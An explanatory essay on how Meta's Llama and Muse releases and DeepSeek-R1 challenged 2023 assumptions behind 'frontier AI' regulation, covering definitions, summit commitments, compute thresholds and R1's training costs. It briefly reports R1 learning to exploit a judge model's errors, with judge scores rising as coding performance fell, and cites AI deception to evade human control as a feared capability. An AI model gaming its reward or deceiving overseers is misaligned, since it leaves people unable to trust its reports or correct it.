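# How open-weight and Chinese models challenged the idea of "frontier AI"

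## What did "frontier AI" mean, and who was expected to build it?

"Frontier AI" is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It spread in the second half of 2023, when governments and companies were drawing up safety rules for systems such as GPT-4, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Those rules were based on the assumption that a few companies, most of them American, trained the strongest models at great cost and kept them on their own servers. Other developers, many of them Chinese, have since published models close to that level for anyone to download. Whether the rules still work depends on which parts of that assumption no longer hold.

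### Weights, access and compute

A modern AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, described training in two phases. During pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of text documents, predicting each next word and gradually improving. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on carefully chosen data to suit particular tasks or make it behave as intended. Pre-training took the vast majority of the computing work in 2023 and gave a model most of its abilities. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can therefore skip pre-training and redo only the fine-tuning, which takes far less computing.

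A developer can keep the file containing a model's weights private or release it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a partner, either on a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor what people ask, refuse some requests, and change the model or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, though its training data and code may stay private. Policy writers often call such models "open source", but programmers usually reserve that term for software whose licence leaves people free to use and change it as they like. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explicitly uses the term in the looser sense, to mean any model that its developer puts online for free, even under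 a licence that limits its use.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The UK government estimated that it had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade. Much of the American debate has focused on the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the computing alone for a training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more in 2023.

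### Danger or rank?

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim in it. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities could be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The definition excluded a specialised model that only designs toxic molecules, however dangerous, because the paper argued that narrower rules would suit it better.

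Anderljung and colleagues included models that "could" have dangerous capabilities in their definition. They did not think any model in use in mid-2023 had shown such capabilities, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, and they wanted rules that applied before anyone knew. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and that some of them would have preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone could show danger.

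The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". The government held the summit because of the dangers of such models, but its definition depended on how a model's capabilities compared with those of other models, not on how dangerous it was. The models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard already met this definition.

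In 2023 the two definitions covered much the same companies. They differ on near-frontier models, which reach a level the best closed model had reached some months earlier. Such a model does not match the best of its day, so it is not frontier AI on the British definition, whatever it can do. On the other definition, it is frontier AI if that level is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this case. They wrote that once regulators knew which capabilities were dangerous, it would be possible to identify training runs likely to produce them, even if those runs did not reach the state of the art.

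But the same paper says a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. Read strictly, the first freely downloadable model with a harmful skill is dangerous, but the next model with the same skill is much less dangerous.

The companies' own definitions were narrower still. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement with three other developers, defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, covered particular models only if they were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier.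 Read literally, these clauses would not have applied to a newcomer's model that only equalled GPT-4. In a second round of commitments that September, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each company was to compare a new model with the best it had itself produced. A company well behind the leaders could then have a model in scope, but only if it signed up.

### The expected builders

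Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. They announced it on 26 July 2023 and opened membership to any organisation that developed and deployed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to their safety. Five days earlier, the White House had announced its first round of commitments from AI companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) lists the signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023), noted that all seven were US companies.

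Meta differed from the other companies on that list because it was already giving model weights to outsiders. It could sign without contradiction because the security pledge covered "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Signatories promised to treat those weights as core intellectual property, limit which employees could access them and guard against theft, but made no commitment about whether to release them.

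Britain invited a broader group, including Chinese organisations and proponents of open models, to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes China among the governments, the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the academic bodies, and Alibaba and Tencent among the companies. It also includes several organisations dedicated to open release, such as Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own. American organisations still featured heavily. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the list, 20 of them headquartered in the United States.

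Six months later the British and South Korean governments held a follow-up summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies signed. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The UK government's press release justifiably emphasized the Chinese and Emirati signatures, since no earlier pledge of this kind had included them.

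China's government did not join the ten countries and the European Union that issued the leaders' statement in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It also did not join the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement on severe risks, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. More Chinese companies signed later. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February 2025 the British government added MiniMax and 01.ai to the company signatories, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had published its R1 model less than three weeks earlier, was not among the additions and had not been on the Bletchley list either.

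The expectation that a few American companies would build frontier AI persisted into 2025. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that a relatively small number of actors produced frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. They put the number at "five to ten firms" in the United States. Their count excluded foreign companies, although they named DeepSeek among the frontier companies that had copied OpenAI's method of training models to reason at length before answering. The domestic count was the relevant one for their proposal, which was that American law should regulate the large companies rather than their individual models.

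### What the writers of 2023 said about open release

The early frontier proposals took the spread of models into account. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier AI needed its own rules, and one was the "Proliferation Problem", that capabilities spread beyond the company that first builds them. They observed that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars while running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could make one.

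They estimated that others commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years, and gave several examples, which they said were not necessarily typical. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an independent group published a comparable system two years later. DeepMind's Gopher overtook OpenAI's GPT-3 after about seven months of development time. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent under $600 training that model to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from one of OpenAI's models, though this method seemed to fall short of the original's abilities.

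"Frontier AI Regulation" described open release as potentially "an important public good" because it lowers the cost of using AI and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. But it favored more caution with frontier models. Security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it, and the paper suggested that developers might similarly hold back dangerous capabilities until someone could show that release was safe. The UK government's discussion paper took a similar position. It described open release as "essential for innovation" and for wider safety research, but warned that users could cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

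The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a companion paper that officials marked as not a statement of policy, predicted that the next frontier models would come from "the few companies with access to the requisite resources". It said open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier" and would pose "different regulatory challenges", which it largely set aside to focus on the leaders.

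### Four assumptions and the tools that rest on them

The tools on offer in 2023 would work well only if frontier developers were few, could be identified by their training compute, were within reach of governments, and kept control of their models after release. Nobody formally listed these assumptions about the industry at the time.

Licensing depends most on there being few developers, because an agency can examine a handful of applicants in depth but not thousands. Under the scheme Anderljung and colleagues discussed, a company would need the government's permission to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one at all, much as a drug maker must pass tests before it can sell a drug. They reserved licensing for the riskiest work and thought it might be excessive for the models of their day. They added that their whole approach might need to change if the resources needed to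 build frontier models became "available to millions of actors rather than a handful". Governments might then do better to regulate how people use the models and to protect against dangerous uses.

That caveat concerns who can *build* a model. Publishing the weights doesn't change the number of builders, but it lets many more people hold a copy, which may be harder for a licensing agency to handle. The agency can refuse a licence to a domestic company that intends to publish, but once the weights are public, anyone can obtain them without applying to the agency.

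Testing a model before release requires a developer that governments can compel, or one that is at least willing to cooperate. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. At Seoul, signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. These steps all take place while only the developer has the model. A government can compel a company on its own soil, but it needs another way to influence a foreign one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, because foreign companies would comply to gain customers there. That is reasonable for companies that sell a service, but much less effective for a company that posts its model online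 for anyone to download for free.

The Seoul commitments applied across borders only to companies that agreed to them. These companies agreed to share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". AGORA's copy defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Compliance was also uneven. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by the research group METR, at one time included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai among the signatories that had yet to publish the safety framework they had promised. Mistral and Inflection were on the same list, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies.

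A developer can withdraw a model if testing missed a problem, but only while it still controls the model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and be able to "quickly roll back deployed models" if the results were bad. Its example of how to keep that ability was to hold off on open release. The UK government's discussion paper likewise noted that a developer can reverse API access, while open release makes a model permanently available. It was understood that a company could not recall published weights, and assumed that the developers who mattered would not publish them, or would wait until it was safe.

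A regulator has to know whom to license and test, preferably before the model exists. A compute threshold helps by setting an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example but did not recommend it. Compute was a practical measure because it is objective and a company knows roughly how much a training run will take before starting it. Any company that can afford a run of that size can probably also afford to comply with the rule.

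*Frontier AI Regulation* also acknowledges two weaknesses in a compute threshold. The first is that better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute. The UK government cited research estimating that the compute needed halved roughly every year. If that pace held, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take an eighth as much in 2026, well below an unchanged threshold. One remedy the paper raises is a threshold that falls over time by formula. The second weakness is that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and publish the weights, and somebody else could then continue the training past it. The paper suggests minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute, which would have extended the rules well beyond the handful of companies they were written for. Two years later, Ball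 and Ramakrishnan doubted that training compute was a good guide at all.

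## What did Meta's Llama releases change?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved further than any other large American company from keeping strong models on private servers, but it began cautiously. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), posted on 24 February that year, offered researchers four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study why such models produce bias, abuse and false statements. The licence ruled out commercial use, and Meta promised to approve applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

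The arrangement lasted about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to take down.

The leak showed that a developer could lose control of a model by accident. It is weaker evidence that this could happen to companies like OpenAI, which did not send their best weights to outside researchers. Meta had tried a middle course, giving the complete file to a vetted group and trusting every member of it, and this failed. LLaMA was also not at the frontier for long. By Meta's figures it was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described in 2022, but OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

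In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the release of LLaMA. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they agreed that outsiders with the full model could find flaws and do research that GPT-4 did not readily allow, and that a few companies might dominate the field without open releases. But they thought Meta had failed to assess the risks properly. They asked how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model was too capable to publish.

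The senators' examples of harm were fairly minor. LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and people had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. A month later, Anderljung and colleagues worried about far more serious harms, such as biological weapons and catastrophic cyberattacks. The senators were more convincing when they warned that a published model would "always be available to bad actors".

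### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, and this time allowed commercial use. The licence was still not open source in the programmers' sense, because it prohibited certain uses and required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for permission. Three days after the release, Meta joined the White House commitments, which included a pledge to protect unreleased weights.

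After the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in March, Meta made releasing weights a business policy with Llama 2. The new model was still behind the leaders, and Meta's researchers conceded in the accompanying paper that a large gap remained between it and GPT-4. Officials could still reasonably expect open models to improve but stay behind the frontier, as the British government did in its companion paper that autumn.

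On 23 July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives the evidence for this claim. It compares the model with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a month old. The percentages below are for competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

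| Model | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.8 | 51.1 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 64.5 | 41.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 53.6 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.1 | 59.4 | 92.0 |

On all three tests, Llama scored higher than the older GPT-4 and slightly lower than GPT-4o. Claude clearly beat it on the science questions but lost to it on mathematics. Human raters were less favorable to Llama. They rated it about level with the January GPT-4, and their comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude were mixed. "Frontier-level" was a fair description if it meant belonging to the leading group, though the original GPT-4 was by then sixteen months old.

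Llama 3.1 therefore had a good claim to be frontier AI under the British definition. But it did not surpass the industry frontier, so the White House commitments, read literally, did not require Meta to red-team it.

Zuckerberg gave his reasons the same day in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that developers could adapt the model to their own needs, keep their data away from an outside supplier, and avoid depending on a company that might change its terms. He estimated that running it cost about half as much as running GPT-4o. He also explained how the release served Meta's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had long constrained what Meta could build, and he did not want a rival to have similar control over Meta in AI. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing one for free would not reduce its revenue as it would OpenAI's.

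The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP story, reported a simpler explanation from doubters, who said Meta had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt the field with a powerful free model. This explanation is compatible with the letter, because a company that is behind and earns its money from advertising gives up little by publishing a model and may hurt competitors that have to charge for theirs.

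On safety, Zuckerberg argued that many people could inspect an open model, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain bad actors who had less, provided everyone had models of a similar generation. The second argument is plausible for computer security, where a defender with more machines can find and repair more flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because extra computing power does not by itself produce a vaccine or get it to people in time.

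He also rejected the idea that America should keep its models closed to deny them to China. He thought Chinese spies could probably steal them anyway, since the weights fit on a small drive and most technology companies had poor defences. In his view, closing the models would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. If he was right about the spying, closed developers' control over their models after release was also less secure.

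With Llama 3.1, a leading Western company deliberately gave up control of a frontier model, which undid the assumption that developers would keep such control. Two other assumptions held up better. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which very few organisations could afford, and it was a well-known company with a known headquarters, which the US government could have summoned, regulated or sued. However, the model's training compute was below the much-discussed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold kept at that level would not have covered it. The model was also hard to run, because at full precision it did not fit on a single server with eight H100s, so most users would rent it from a hosting company.

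### The Commerce Department's answer

A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the US government gave its view on whether to restrict such releases. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and suitable regulation of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the work, asking for comments in February 2024 and receiving 332.

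NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted only the risk that open weights added beyond that posed by closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. This made a case for restriction hard to prove, because most research examined models that developers had already released and provided little evidence of what the next one would add.

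On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help than they could get from the internet. Designing a weapon might not be the hardest part, because making the material still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1 reported similar results. Pairs of people planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack did not do significantly better with the model than without it. In a separate study, 62 Meta volunteers attempted hacking exercises with only the internet and then with the model as well, and the model made no significant difference. Meta was testing its own product, but it did at least try to measure whether the model gave people extra help, which is what NTIA wanted to know.

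The evidence on cyberattacks was less settled. NTIA noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, and that open models could help with malware and finding software flaws. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. But attackers already had plenty of free tools, and defenders could use open models on sensitive data without sending it to another company. Academics and non-profits could also do safety research without needing a developer's permission.

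NTIA accepted that users could strip out safeguards and that nobody could feasibly reverse a release, but it concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. For the present, it advised that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's fact sheet (2024) was more favorable to open weights, presenting the recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models' key components widely available.

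Monitoring the best closed models could give officials an early warning, because NTIA expected abilities that appeared in those models to reach open ones "within months or years". If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the government would have some time to act before an open model caught up. NTIA also recommended measuring the delay between closed and open models.

NTIA acknowledged that the warning might come too late. Without better research and monitoring, evidence that justified a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the ability in question. The plan could also work only if the government could stop the publisher, which was a reasonable assumption in July 2024, when the company in the news was Meta.

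### What Meta publishes now

Llama fell short of the prediction in Zuckerberg's letter that it would become the most advanced family of models in the industry from 2025. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was poorly received, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to measure it. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Meta then reorganised. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, made its cofounder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer, and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

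Zuckerberg's language changed at about the same time. That July, he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, 2025). The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Outside Meta's own apps, only selected partners could use it, through a private API preview, which made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg did say that the Muse family would include new open models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

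The first, Muse Glimmer, arrived on 10 August 2026 with 30 billion parameters. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* quotes Meta as saying that it uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the model, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that he also described American open models as critical to challenging those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. In 2024 he had mentioned China mainly as likely to steal American models. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away strong models of their own, and he was asking Washington to support an American response.

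Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 and to give an independent board the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether the company met them. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta had not decided whether to release the new model's weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

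Two announcements in October 2026 made the division between Meta's closed and open models fairly clear. *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, introduced Meta's most capable models, which it offers through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. Three days later, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced weights that anyone can download. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta says it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training before release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, judged that it was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added.

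Meta now publishes small models and a strong older one, but not its best. Safety may be part of the reason, as Zuckerberg said in 2025, but one of his main arguments for openness has also weakened, because Meta did not sell access to models in 2024 and now does. Even the open model has commercial restrictions. Lambert notes that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence to deploy it in products, and that the conditions also cover the model's outputs and derivative models, though he expects many users to ignore them.

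Meta's retreat restored its control over its most capable models, much as was hoped in the policy papers of 2023. It did less to support the wider assumption, because Meta was no longer the leading publisher of open weights. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open well ahead of any other American open model but behind two Chinese ones from the summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, which the American startup Reflection had just announced, he counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one.

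## What did DeepSeek-R1 show, and what did it not show?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that relies heavily on AI for trading. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and made the weights free to download. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, but had kept its weights and method secret. Ball (2025) recalled in a Lawfare article, *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, that many observers had assumed the method put OpenAI years ahead of any foreign company. R1 roughly matched o1 at mathematics and programming.

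Word spread that DeepSeek had trained such a model for under $6 million, despite American controls on AI chip exports to China. People drew broad conclusions from this about chips, China and regulation. Whether they were right depends on how DeepSeek made R1 and on what the cost figure includes.

### The base model

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had published in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters. In most of the model's layers, a small routing component sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to 8 of 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. This design lets it store as much as a very large model while needing far less arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters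 for every token.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this design to a Google translation model of 2020 and to Mixtral, a language model of January 2024, and notes that DeepSeek published its own variant the same month. DeepSeek also sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic at low precision and having the chips calculate while they exchanged data. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, estimated that Meta had used about twice as much compute on Llama 3 70B, a clearly weaker model, and attributed the difference mainly to better algorithms.

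### Rewarding right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model. That September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement on costs, test scores and safety.

Developers usually begin by showing a model worked solutions that people have written. DeepSeek skipped this step in its first experiment because it thought human examples might limit what the model could discover. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The tasks had answers that software could check. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the model's code against tests. A correct attempt earned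 1 and an incorrect one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek graded each attempt against the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely, with limits on the size of each update. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only on a base model that can already solve hard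 problems sometimes, which is why Epoch AI thought that getting a good, cheap base model was most of the difficulty.

DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length. Late in training, the model used the word "wait" much more often as it stopped to check earlier steps.

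Guo and colleagues presented this as reasoning that emerged by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On DeepSeek's r1*, a commentary from the week of the release, because the base model had learned from text full of the usual ways of solving problems. The Nature supplement partly supports this. V3's training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

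The method is also limited to tasks with a reliable check, and no program can check whether an essay is good. DeepSeek could have used another model as the judge, but found that R1 would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment, the judge's scores went up while performance on programming problems went down.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero wrote poorly, its output was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. To fix this, DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0. A round of reinforcement learning, with a small reward for keeping to one language, then raised the score to 74.0.

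DeepSeek then used this version to produce solutions in bulk and kept the good ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them. In a last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used judge models to score helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model might exploit the judges.

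The finished R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. The later training stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. Its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges open-ended answers, rose from 24.7 to 87.6, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 75.8 to 71.5.

DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. This process, called distillation, needed no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek (2025) claimed in its release notice that the two largest matched o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's o1. Ball noted that some of the six could run on a good consumer laptop. Epoch AI thought that the ease of distillation might explain why OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, since anyone who collected enough of it could teach another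 model to reason.

### Scores and price beside o1

The Nature supplement compares R1 with V3 and the December 2024 version of o1. The tests here cover competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench), practical software work (SWE-bench Verified and Aider) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). All figures are percentages.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
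| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. Epoch suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. Mowshowitz also ranked R1 slightly below o1, and further below o1 Pro, a more expensive version. R1 had nearly caught up with the o1 model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, which it had not yet released. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator.

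The difference in price was much larger. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. Reasoning models can differ a lot in how many tokens they use, so the cost of a whole task is a better comparison. Kartik Valmeekam, quoted by Mowshowitz, ran R1 on a set of planning puzzles and found it 21 times cheaper than o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, for similar results.

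Epoch AI thought most of the 27-fold price gap came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost, rather than from R1 being cheaper to run. Prices at other hosts support this. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was charging $8 per million tokens for R1, well above DeepSeek's price but far below OpenAI's.

### What the $5.6 million counts

The famous cost figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips spent on V3's training run by $2, an assumed hourly rental price per chip. It did the same calculation for R1 in the Nature supplement, eight months after R1's release.

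| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: handling longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

In January 2025, many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1, although it covered only V3, the base model. When the Nature paper came out, some headlines left out the cost of V3. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented the cost of the last training steps as the total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. The $5.6 million and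 the $294,000 add up to roughly $5.9 million.

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's stated cost for V3 plausible given the model's size and the amount of training data, although some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. If anything, the figure was high, because the chips seem to have run at only about 23 percent of their theoretical capacity. Before DeepSeek published the cost of turning V3 into R1, Epoch estimated it at about $1 million. This was more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave, partly because Epoch had to guess how many attempts the model made at each training step.

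The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated in the report. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At around $25,000 each, roughly the going price of Nvidia's similar H100, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $50 million.

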